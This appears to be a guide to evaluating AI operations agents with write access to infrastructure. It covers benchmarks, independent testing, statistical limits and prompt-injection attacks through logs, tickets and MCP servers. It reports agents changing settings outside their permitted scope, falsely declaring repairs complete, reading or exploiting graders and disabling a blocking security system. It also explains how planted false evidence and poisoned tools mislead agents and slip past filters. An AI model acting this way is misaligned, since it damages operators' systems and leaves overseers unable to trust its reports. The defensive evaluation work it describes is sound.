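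Correctness depended most on how clearly the request identified the target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the request identified the target uniquely, but only 8.6% were at the vaguest level, with references such as "the old one". The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would hit a shared or production system.

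Agents exceeded the intended scope most often in the areas closest to an operations agent's job. The rate was 14.4% for tasks on issue trackers and project boards, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The last figure rests on few tasks (Ji and colleagues count three families in one place and list seven in another). They attribute the high rates to traffic rules, quotas and alert settings being shared, so a change meant for one service affects others.

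This stress test switched off all confirmation prompts and replaced kubectl with a mock that imitates its commands and error messages. It covered Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and newer models may act more cautiously. A company can also avoid much of the problem by naming the exact deployment in its request to the agent, but that works only when a person writes the request. An alert about failing orders doesn't name a deployment, so the agent has to choose its own target.

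The software around the model also affects how often it stops to ask questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program and in 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs.

Stronger models still make changes they shouldn't. Fu and colleagues tested ten models in *Incident-Arena* in October, and in 448 of the 1,948 failures they classified, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. Where they had a record of the setting, more than half of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. Unpermitted changes were the main problem in 8.7% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, 20.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 30.9% of Grok 4.7's.

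### Repairs that don't last and commands that do damage

A service can start responding again before the repair is finished. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full administrator rights on 12 infrastructure tasks, three times each. The tasks included rebuilding a storage array and recovering a damaged database. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether it still worked after a restart or a reapplied configuration, and 38.9% of those on whether the agents had cleaned up after themselves. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the cleanup figure could be very different on another set of tasks. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

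Fu and colleagues designed their benchmark around this problem. It has 20 tasks on three realistic applications, and a repair passes only if the service performs normally under continuing traffic, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, the data is intact, and the agent has stayed within its permitted scope. Across 3,000 trials, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 59.0% averaged over its settings, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.0%. (For the best single setting, the paper gives 60.0%, 64.3% and 65% in different places.) Longer reasoning raised the average pass rate by less than five percentage points and more than doubled the cost.

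In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but it still failed 41% of the time. Often it declared the incident over before the system had recovered. In other trials it kept making changes after the fix and undid its own work, for example by setting a limit on database connections correctly and then raising it past the safe maximum. Agents also declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595 trials in which they had made only part of it. An agent's report that an incident is resolved is therefore weak evidence, and the company should use its own monitoring to decide when to close the incident.

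Gao and colleagues also had a language model check logged commands against seven categories of danger, and they kept 27 flags among 16,511 commands. Twenty-two were attempts to inspect or exploit the grading system. Three others destroyed data that the agent was supposed to repair. In one case the agent deleted a live copy of a database's data, and in another it wiped a whole node to make it rejoin its cluster. The last two switched off a security system across seven machines because one of its profiles was blocking the agent.

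The count of five damaging commands in 16,511 can't be treated as a risk rate because the records are incomplete. Logs exist for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and for one model they cover just one attempt out of 36. There is also no full record of which commands the reviewer cleared, so an unflagged command may not have been reviewed.

Results from one task give direct evidence that the review missed harm. The task involves a damaged database whose missing records survive only in a separate recovery log, and opening the database can make it discard that log. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once, yet the review flagged destructive file operations for only two. Opening a database is an ordinary diagnostic step, so a reviewer that searches for dangerous-looking commands will tend to pass it.

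### When a score is wrong

The simple checks in the older benchmarks let agents pass without repairing anything. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that keeps restarting pods passes 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. Each restart clears the alert for a while, so the check passes even though the defect is still there. A company that relied on the score could choose an agent that does little more than restart pods. Unlike real faults, those in ITBench and AIOpsLab are caused by a program that runs as a visible pod in the same cluster, so an agent can find the program and switch it off.

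Some agents target the grader. In InfraBench, one combination ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores, and another twice downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues disclosed this but did not change the scores. In an early version of *Incident-Arena*, Claude Opus 5 found a way to run its own code on the pod that did the grading, although it had no general credentials for the cluster. Fu and colleagues attribute this to their own setup, which left out the instructions for submitting an answer. The episode matters for decisions about write access because an agent with narrow permissions broke into a neighbouring program when it couldn't finish its task by the intended route.

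Scores can also be too low. SRE-Marathon accepts a diagnosis only if it matches an approved name for the cause, so a correct diagnosis worded differently gets no credit. Almost no live benchmark also tests whether an agent leaves a healthy system alone. Fu and colleagues compared their benchmark with six others that run on live systems and found that only AIOpsLab, of the seven, has healthy-system cases, where two problems test whether the agent notices that nothing is wrong. Benchmarks without such cases don't penalize an agent for always changing something, but in production many alerts are false alarms that call for no change.

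### What a buyer can infer from a published score

Vendors have begun to use these benchmarks. According to Clark and colleagues, SREGym featured in the releases of Devin Oncall, an agent from Cognition that responds to alerts, and Scout 1.0, a model from the monitoring company Datadog. A buyer who sees such a score should first check whether it measures diagnosis, repair or both. On the same runs, Stratus with Sonnet scored 61.5% for diagnosis, 78.5% for repair and 54.8% for both.

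A benchmark score applies only to the combination of agent, model and permissions that was tested. Stratus's repair rate nearly halved when Kimi replaced Sonnet, and in SRE-Marathon, five methods went from making things worse for users to making them better when only the model changed. If a vendor switches to a new or cheaper model, the old score no longer describes its product.

Consistency across repeated runs matters more than the average success rate. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a November test of office work, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 completed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the tasks with three scored runs, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% but all three times on only 50.0%. For half of the tasks with mixed results, the agent in a failing run did something it had to avoid, such as making an offer nobody had approved. For infrastructure, Fu and colleagues similarly estimate that GPT-6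 Astra, which averages 59.0%, would pass the same task three times in a row only 41.0% of the time. A company gets one attempt per incident, so a vendor's best-of-three score, even if accurate, would overstate how often the agent succeeds in use.

Few benchmarks include human engineers, so a buyer usually can't tell whether a score of 60% is good. Fu and colleagues cite one exception, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults on live databases and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. This is a single study of one kind of system, so the gap may be different for Kubernetes.

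A repair rate also leaves out what happened when the agent failed. If a company had 200 incidents a year and its agent performed as GPT-6 Astra did in *Incident-Arena*, the agent would fail to repair about 82 of them, and in about seven of those the main problem would be that it had changed something off limits. The numbers could be lower, because the company's incidents may well be easier than the benchmark's. The company might tolerate seven unauthorised changes a year if they were all to connection limits, but even one could be too many if it deleted a volume, and no published score distinguishes between the two.

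A poor score on public problems is a good reason to refuse an agent write access, since a company's systems are unlikely to be simpler than a demo online shop. If the agent scores well, it is worth the expense of testing it on the company's own past incidents, under the company's permissions, and counting the damage it does.

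## Independent evaluation before production

A company that wants to test an agent on its own incidents must first decide who will run the test. The vendor knows the agent best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An evaluation is independent if the evaluator did not build the agent, chooses the cases, hides the correct answers from the agent and its builder, sees a full record of what the agent did, and can report a failure without the vendor's permission.

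### What each condition prevents

Middleware's *OpsAI vs Resolve AI* compares an operations agent that Middleware sells with a competitor's, over seven rounds that Middleware chose and scored itself. In the sixth, the competitor's agent found the cause a minute sooner, but Middleware called the round a draw because only its own agent had also written a code change ready to merge. Customers may well care more about the code change, but Middleware had a commercial interest in how the round was scored.

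If a vendor knows the test cases in advance, its engineers can tune the agent to them, even without meaning to cheat. Grafana's *Introducing o11y-bench* describes a benchmark with public tasks and grading logic, so anyone can check the scoring but also practise on the tasks.

The evaluator needs the full record because an agent's own report can be wrong. When researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley annotated 310 runs of an operations agent, they listed "hallucinating success" among the failures, which an evaluator can't detect from the final report alone. The record should also come from a source the vendor can't edit, such as the API server's request log.

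Outsiders can face consequences for reporting a failure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that AI developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors set their own criteria and disclose their financial ties. Their recommendations are for audits of the largest AI developers, but a company hiring a tester can write both requirements into the contract.

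An evaluation can meet most of these conditions and still be worth little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) scores an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the records. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Even a regulator's audit gets a 0 if it uses the agent's own model to check the agent's account of its work.

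| Condition | Vendor's test | Buyer's internal team | Outside tester | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not build the agent | No | Yes, for a bought agent | Yes | Usually |
| Chooses the cases | Yes, with an interest in the result | Yes | If the contract allows it | Yes, but on other systems |
| Holds back the answers | No | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Sees every action | Yes | If the product exports them | If given access | Yes, if it runs the agent itself |
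| Can report a failure | Yes, but has reason not to | To management | Depends on the contract | Yes |

For most companies, the internal team is the best choice to run the test, because it has records of past incidents and knows what fixed them. An outside tester can then choose some of the cases and check the raw records. If the company built the agent itself, the engineers who built it shouldn't grade it.

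### Tests of commercial agents so far

Few independent tests of commercial operations agents seem to exist. Takayama's trial of the AWS agent is one, but it covered only two operations. The commercial agents that researchers tested on SREGym and Incident-Arena were general coding agents, not operations products.

The database company ClickHouse gave five models real monitoring data and concluded that they could not yet find the causes of incidents unaided (InfoQ, 2025). The test covered models rather than finished products, and much stronger models have since come out. Augment Code, itself a vendor, compared five operations products in 2026 and wrote that no independent benchmark measured how accurately they found causes.

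Vendors test their own agents, some heavily. Itiel Shwartz, chief technology officer of the Kubernetes company Komodor, says in KubeFM's *AI SRE and Kubernetes Observability* that of the time his team spends on a new AI feature, 10% goes to building it and 80% to validating it. A buyer can't judge the results from the hours spent, and should ask for the test cases and which ones the agent failed.

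### Replaying past incidents

Replaying old incidents is the easiest way to begin. The evaluator picks incidents whose causes engineers have already established, writes down the cause and every acceptable repair, and gives the agent only the signals that were available before the repair began. The agent must not have access to the written review of the incident or the chat from that day, because it could look up the answer there.

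Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes the replay system Datadog built for its own operations agent. Each test case pairs a hidden cause with a snapshot of the signals around the incident. At first the snapshots held only signals related to the fault, and the agent scored better than it did in real investigations. When Datadog added unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by about 11%. The company also lost 35% of its test cases because the data needed to rebuild them had expired. A company that may want to test an agent next year should therefore start saving complete snapshots now.

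iLert, another vendor, records live investigations. Its chief executive, Birol Yildiz, explains in Software Engineering Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* that iLert saves every tool call and its output, runs a new model or prompt on the same case, and compares the two final reports. It is trying two ways to compare them, a language model as judge and a cheaper numerical measure of how similar the texts are. The numerical measure is a poor check on write access, because two reports that differ only in the name of the deployment to restart are nearly identical as text.

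Replaying a recorded incident can test an agent's diagnosis and the first change it proposes, but not much after that. If the agent restarts a database that the engineers left alone, the recording can't show what would have happened next.

### Breaking a copy of production

The evaluator needs a running copy of production with simulated traffic to see the effects of a change, and has to introduce faults into it deliberately. The agent should have the same tools and permissions it would have in production. The faults can come from the company's incident history, and some can overlap, as in SRE-Marathon. Some trials should be false alarms, which most live benchmarks leave out.

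The Incident-Arena benchmark's procedure is worth copying. Fu and colleagues first measured the healthy system to define recovery before any agent ran. They then ran each task with a known good repair, which had to pass, and with no repair, which had to fail. After the agent finished, traffic continued for another three minutes while a program measured errors and delays. If any evidence was missing, the trial counted as a failure.

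The evaluator also has to check services that the agent had no reason to touch. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) tests agents on a network with services already running, and checks after every run that each service still meets a list of conditions. It calls a run a "dangerous success" if the agent completes the task but breaks an existing service. None of the agents tested did this, partly because the network kept customers in separate routing tables, which prevented one from affecting another. A copy of production that is tidier or better separated than the original will make an agent look safer than it is.

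Running a full copy is expensive. Yildiz says iLert tests its agent by breaking its own staging system, but can't run these tests in large numbers because it doesn't want to pay for several copies of it.

### Shadow running

In the last step, the agent works on live incidents without write access. It proposes a change, and the engineers on duty make the repair themselves. Nobody selected these incidents for the test, and they cannot have been in the model's training data or known to its builder beforehand.

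The evaluator should save each proposal with a timestamp before the engineers act and, for at least some incidents, hide it from them until afterwards. Engineers who have read a plausible proposal are more likely to follow it, which would inflate the rate of agreement. Judging every proposal afterwards, including those made for false alarms, has to be part of somebody's job, because Yildiz found that customers don't rate investigations even when iLert prompts them to.

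When the agent and the engineers disagree during shadow running, nobody learns for certain what the agent's change would have done, but the evaluator can recreate the most worrying disagreements in the copy of production. Shadow running is also slow, because a company with 200 incidents a year gets only about 50 cases in three months, and perhaps two or three of any one kind.

### What to score

Suppose version 41 of a shop's checkout service causes errors, and the correct repair is to return to version 40. The evaluator should score each part of the agent's proposal separately, because the company most needs to know which parts are correct, and a single pass or fail would hide that.

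| Part | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Roll back | Restart |
| Target | The checkout deployment in production | The deployment of the same name in staging |
| Parameters | Version 40 | "An earlier version" |
| Unnecessary actions | None | Also doubles the memory limit |
| Refusal or escalation | Calls an engineer if version 40 is missing | Installs version 38 without asking |

Evaluations should score unnecessary actions separately, even when they look harmless. In Incident-Arena, agents that made the full repair and then changed nothing else passed 69.6% of the time, while those that made further changes passed 53.0% of the time.

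An agent can also appear safe because it does very little. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, counts safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful separately. Suppose an operations agent faces 100 incidents, acts correctly in 60, does harm in 5 and achieves nothing in 35. It did harm in 5% of all incidents, but in 7.7% (5 of 65) of those where it did something relevant. If the next version is more capable and acts more often, the 7.7% rate is the better guide to how often it will do harm. Calling an engineer when that was the right decision should count as a safe action rather than a failure to act.

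### Google's evaluation pipeline

Google has published the most detailed account of how a company continuously tests an operations agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe software that reconstructs what human responders did in each incident from chat messages, notes and commands. These reconstructions become the test data, which has three grades of labels. Simple automatic rules produce the bronze labels, and human experts verify the gold ones. A program produces the silver labels, which Google calibrates against the gold labels and requires to meet a minimum quality.

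The grades matter because wrong labels distort the score. An agent that was always right would score only 90% against labels that were wrong one time in ten. Google regularly has experts review a varied sample of incidents, and uses the results to estimate the agent's true precision (how often its proposed repairs are right). It also collects gold labels during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion.

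Every night, Google runs its agents on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. A language model grades the reasoning and tool calls against the gold record. A program checks the final repair for an exact match, so "roll back" fails unless the agent also names the right program and version. Exact matching suits write access because an agent that gets the target nearly right would still change the wrong thing. It can also reject a different repair that would have worked, which probably happened with Qi and colleagues' list of valid repairs.

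The model judge is the weaker part of the evaluation. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine model judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say whether the judge and the agent run on the same model, or how often the judge agrees with the experts.

They also don't report precision, recall (the share of needed repairs the agent proposed), the number of test incidents, or a pass mark for releasing a version or letting the agent act with less supervision. Other companies can copy the design, but they can't tell from the paper how well Google's agent performs. By the conditions above, this is Google's internal test of its own agent, with unpublished results.

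### How much a clean record proves

An agent that causes harm once in every 100 actions would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 300 single-action trials without causing harm. If the true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p after n harmless trials. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials.

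Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives it for samples of more than 30. The table applies the rule to an agent that makes 500 changes a month.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | Harmful actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50 a month |
| 300 | 1% | 5 a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every two months |
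| 18,000 | 0.017% | 1 a year |

These are upper limits, and the agent may be much safer. But a company that wants evidence of no more than one harmful action a year would need 18,000 clean trials. GPT-6 Astra trials in Incident-Arena cost $3.28 on average, so the model fees alone would be about $59,000. Finding enough cases would be harder, since a company with 200 incidents a year would take 90 years to collect 18,000. Bracciale and colleagues want no more than about one run in 100,000 to damage neighbouring services, which would take 300,000 clean runs to support. Their pilot had a perfect record but at most 20 runs per interface on each task, so rates of up to 14% are still plausible.

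*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that if harm is rare enough, a clean result from any test of feasible size is uninformative. For the worst actions, such as deleting a storage volume, removing the permission is better than trying to show that the agent will never use it.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages. If the 300 trials were 240 restarts, 50 scaling changes and 10 rollbacks, the limits are about 1.3% for restarts and 6% for scaling changes. Ten rollbacks are too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives a limit of 26%. A vendor that reports "0% harmful actions" without the number of trials has given no limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that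 the 0% may be rounded down from a small number of harmful actions.

A count of zero also depends on how hard the evaluator looked for harm, and on whether the trials were independent. Running 30 incidents ten times each gives 300 results, but an agent that handles an incident safely once will probably do so again. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics for the similar problem of auditors who share blind spots:

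effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs of one incident, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (none) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.5, ten runs of an incident count as about 1.8 independent ones, so the 300 results count as about 55 and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%. If ρ is 1, the 300 results count as 30 and the limit is 10%. Repeated runs still help show whether an agent is consistent, but when testing for rare harm it is better to spend the money on different incidents.

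Even 300 different incidents support the limit only if future incidents resemble them. Those 300 also don't cover attacks in which someone writes instructions into a log, so such attacks need separate tests.

### Which changes void a result

A company's own test result, like a benchmark score, covers only the exact model, prompt, tools, permissions and cluster used in the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. For an operations agent, that means recording the exact version of each part next to the score.

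| What changed | Why the old result may fail | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model, even under the same name | Any decision may differ | All replays and live faults, then a new shadow period |
| Prompt or stored memory | A fix for one kind of incident can spoil others | All replays, then live faults wherever the proposed action changed |
| Tools or MCP server | The agent sees and does different things | Live faults, because old recordings lack the new outputs |
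| Narrower permissions | The agent may look for a way round a refusal | Live trials of the newly forbidden actions |
| Wider permissions | The new actions have no record | Enough trials of each new action for its own limit |
| Cluster | The copy no longer matches production | Update the copy, then rerun faults on the changed services and those that depend on them |

A small change to an agent can make it much worse. Datadog once made its agent start each investigation with the name of the service that raised the alert. This helped in the few cases the team had tried, but it also brought in irrelevant signals that made other investigations worse. More recently, a new way of reasoning about tools did well on a small set of cases but worse on the full set, which Datadog runs every week and for each new model.

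An agent's performance can depend as much on its tools as on its model. Bracciale and colleagues gave one model the same network task through two interfaces. It failed all six times with a raw command line and succeeded all six times with a tool that accepted only well-formed service requests. The sample is tiny, but it is reason enough not to assume that an agent's score will hold with a new MCP server.

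Old logs can reduce the retesting needed after a rule change. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, replay each logged run under the new rules up to the first point where something would have happened differently. Runs that would have gone the same way need no new test. The method works poorly for rules that refuse an action and let the agent try again, because the old log contains no refusals. In one experiment, the researchers couldn't judge either of two such rules from a log of 7,200 runs. They then restored the saved state of only the runs that a new rule would have interrupted and continued from there. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with about half as many calls to the agent.

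This works only if nothing else has changed without the evaluator's knowledge. Vendors can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the contract should require them to give notice first. As a backup, the company can replay a small fixed set of incidents every night and suspend write access if the results change.

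## Attacks through logs, tickets and MCP servers

Replays and shadow runs are weak evidence of how an agent handles attacks, because in ordinary incidents nobody is trying to mislead it. An attacker can try without an account on the cluster, by getting text into something the agent reads. Most online services routinely log text that strangers send them.

### How outside text becomes a repair

If someone tries to log in to a shop as "tomato", the login service may log an error that user "tomato" does not exist, including the name to help engineers diagnose the problem. If an attacker enters an instruction instead, the agent's model reads it along with the rest of the log. Prompt injection works because language models don't reliably separate the data they are meant to study from the instructions they are meant to follow. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on AI systems that investigate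 break-ins, lists other strings that outsiders choose and cloud logs copy word for word, including file names, request parameters and browser user-agent strings.

A support ticket is an even easier route because it is all free text. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) adds another route, the labels and annotations on Kubernetes objects, which any team that deploys to the cluster can usually write.

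*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., 2025), the first security study of operations agents, traces the full path of an attack. The target was a demonstration social network with an agent running GPT-4o. An attack program with no inside knowledge sent 120 faulty requests to the network's public pages and filled the input fields with a short text. The text gave a false cause for the errors and recommended fixing them by installing software from a source the attacker controlled. The text ended up in 29 log entries and other records.

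The faulty requests also raised an alert for too many errors, and the alert started the agent. The agent read several metrics and then the web server's log, where it found the planted text. It accepted the false cause and proposed the attacker's fix. It also looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and included it in its report. This true detail would make the false diagnosis more convincing to anyone asked to approve the repair. The attacker had no permissions on the cluster and needed none, because the agent had its own.

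### Success rates in two studies

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials across three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were the software installation, a downgrade to a version with a known security hole, and a change that weakened a security setting. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1). The rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel booking application where outsiders could write only into web addresses, which garble ordinary text. In a further test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert, and the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

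Vendors have since replaced both models, and newer ones probably resist these attacks better. The 90% also counts proposals, so an approver might have stopped some of them.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some of them much newer. Shah placed 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls in real AWS resources, such as application logs, error reports and software build output. Each attack contained a command, such as one to give a role more permissions or to download and run a program. The agent could read these resources and issue commands, but the test program intercepted every command before it ran. Shah ran each model on each item five times under each of three sets of instructions. The table shows the results when the instructions said the agent could investigate and fix problems.

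| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
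| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but in 19.4% of attack trials it issued some other dangerous command, which it never did on harmless logs. The attacks therefore probably affected it too. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as in attack trials, so its dangerous commands aren't evidence that the attacks affected it. Some of the harmless logs were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands engineers had already run, and an agent that repeats commands it finds in logs is dangerous even if nobody is attacking it.

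Sonnet flagged the planted text in 71.9% of attack trials, far more often than most of the other models. But flagging an attack didn't always prevent harm. Gemini flagged one text as suspicious and removed the attacker's web address from the command, then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

Sonnet's rate was zero in 160 trials, and Shah gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the true rate. That limit may be too low, because the trials were 32 attacks repeated five times each. If the repeats add no new information, the limit is about 11%.

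When the agent was instructed to report its findings and not execute any fixes, seven of the eight models issued the planted command in under 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. This instruction is easy to add, but like the PocketOS agent's rule against destructive commands, it relies on the model obeying. A company that doesn't want the agent to run commands should remove the tool that runs them.

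Shah didn't test any commercial operations agents, wrote all the attacks by hand, and identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, which can misclassify commands. The results are better evidence of wide differences between models than of how safe any particular product is.

### Why filters miss false evidence

The best-known injections are commands, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten of these on the target that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and mostly ignored it in the rest. A false explanation delivered the same way usually succeeded.

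*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between "attribution confusion" and "judgment manipulation". In the first, an agent mistakes planted data for an instruction from its user. In the second, the agent knows it is reading data, but the data is false and leads it to a bad decision. An agent can't avoid judgment manipulation by ignoring instructions in logs, because it has to believe some of what the logs contain to do its job.

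Filters that scan text before the model reads it are mostly built to detect instructions. A false statement that an old program version is causing errors looks just like a true one, and telling them apart requires investigating the incident. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every text that Pasquini and colleagues planted, and the research detector DataSentinel caught 15%. In Shah's tests, Prompt Shields caught one of 32 attacks, the most blatant, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool output. Shah found that the filters detected the same attacks without the surrounding log format, so a buyer who tests a filter on bare attack text will overestimate it.

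Most of these planted texts still recommended a fix, but an attacker could supply only false facts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone reports failures for a sound software library and successes for a malicious one, with no suspicious sentence in any report, until a coding agent starts recommending the malicious one. An attacker might similarly target an operations agent by sending a burst of deliberately failing requests just after a security update, so that the agent blames the update and rolls it back. Neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Shah measured attacks of this kind.

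An agent that at first refuses to act on false evidence may give in when pressed again. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), two programs were quarantined as suspected malware, and policy required a confirmed vendor verdict before release. An unverified report listed them as clean, and the operator blamed the agent for the quarantine and told it to restore them. Claude Code, running GPT-5.6 Sol, initially refused because the report was unverified, but released both files after the operator pressed again. This is one selected case, so it doesn't show how often agents fail this way. However, an attacker who can reply to a ticket can also repeat a request.

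Pasquini and colleagues had more success removing outsiders' text than trying to recognise malicious text. Their defence, AIOpsShield, first sends a harmless marker through every public input and records the log entries and fields where it appears. Once the agent is running, a program replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12" before the agent sees them. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. When the researchers repeated the earlier attacks against this defence, none worked. On 12 ordinary operations tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

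This is a strong result, but the attackers in the repeat trials hadn't adapted to the defence. A new release can add a log line that the defence doesn't cover, and some log entries have too little structure for a program to find the outsider's part. Sometimes the outsider's text is needed for the diagnosis, as when one malformed request crashes a service. Blanking out the body of a ticket would also make the ticket useless. The defence doesn't change the number of errors, so an attacker can still create a false alarm.

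Checking the command an agent wants to run can catch an attack even when the deception goes unnoticed. Shah reports that such checks caught some attacks the input filters had missed, but gives no rate. A separate program can also require evidence from a second source before it allows a change.

### Vetting an MCP server

Someone who controls an MCP server can attack an agent without planting anything in a log, because the server produces the tool output that the agent reads. The server often holds the cluster credentials as well. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield doesn't protect against a malicious tool. A company should vet an MCP server as it would any other program with access to production.

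The company should first check who publishes the server and whether the copy it is about to install comes from them. Narasimha's list of threats to Kubernetes agents includes server images with names that imitate a genuine project. The company should then pin the version by its digest, a fingerprint of the exact contents, because a tag such as "latest" can refer to different code later. Someone should periodically check that version against the project's security advisories and public vulnerability databases, starting before installation. A legitimate server with a bug can do as much damage as a malicious one. For example, if a server builds its kubectl command by pasting the model's text into a shell, a crafted pod name can make it run a second command. A pinned version doesn't receive fixes automatically, so someone has to be responsible for updating it.

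#### Whose credentials the server uses

Authorization is optional in the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that a server running as a local program should take its credentials from its environment. On an engineer's laptop, these are often the engineer's own credentials. A remote server that supports authorization must check that each access token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token. This prevents someone from using a token issued for a harmless server on one that controls production.

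These rules cover only the connection between the agent and the server. The server's own credentials determine what it can do to the cluster, and the company has to limit those separately. If the agent's token doesn't permit an operation, the server can reply with the permissions required, and the agent's software is then supposed to request a new token that combines the old permissions with the new ones. A session that began with reading logs may therefore end with permission to make changes, unless whoever runs the system that issues tokens has limited what it can grant.

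#### Whether "read-only" is enforced

An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels, called annotations, are only hints. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, released in November, requires agent software to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, which is a sensible default, but they say agent software varies in how strictly it applies this. Most agent software also trusts any server that someone has installed.

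An MCP server's read-only mode is better than a read-only label because it may block changes, but it still depends on the server's code being correct. The reliable way to prevent changes is to give the server a cluster identity without write permission. An evaluator can then call every tool, including those labeled read-only, and check the API server's log for attempted changes.

#### Whether tools can change after approval

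The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so it also reads any instructions hidden in them, just as it reads text in a log. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning. A publisher can also get a harmless description approved and change it later. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after approval without alerting anyone, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change. Microsoft says it has fixed this in its own agent but doesn't explain how.

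The protocol lets a server send a notification when its tool list changes. Since July, agent software receives these notifications only if it requests them. Even then, a malicious server can change its tools without sending one.

The July version makes some checks easier. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, each request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the server can block tools by name. Blocking by name doesn't help if a tool keeps its name but changes what it does. A company can instead save a fingerprint of the full tool list at approval, including every description and input, and refuse to connect if the list differs. Lists now come in a fixed order and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), no longer vary between connections, so a difference should mean a real change.

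A fingerprint of the tool list doesn't detect changes to the code behind the tools. If the company runs the server itself, pinning the version prevents such changes. If the publisher hosts it, the publisher can replace the code at any time without changing the tool descriptions, and the only dependable limit is what the server's credentials allow.

### The Rule of Two

Narasimha describes a rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two", that helps decide which sessions need supervision. Serious harm from an attack usually requires a session to combine three things:

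- untrusted input
- access to sensitive data or privileged actions
- the ability to change state or send data out

A session may have any two of these without supervision, but not all three. The rule builds on programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which concerns data theft and so covers only sending data out. Meta's rule also covers changes to systems, which matter more for an operations agent.

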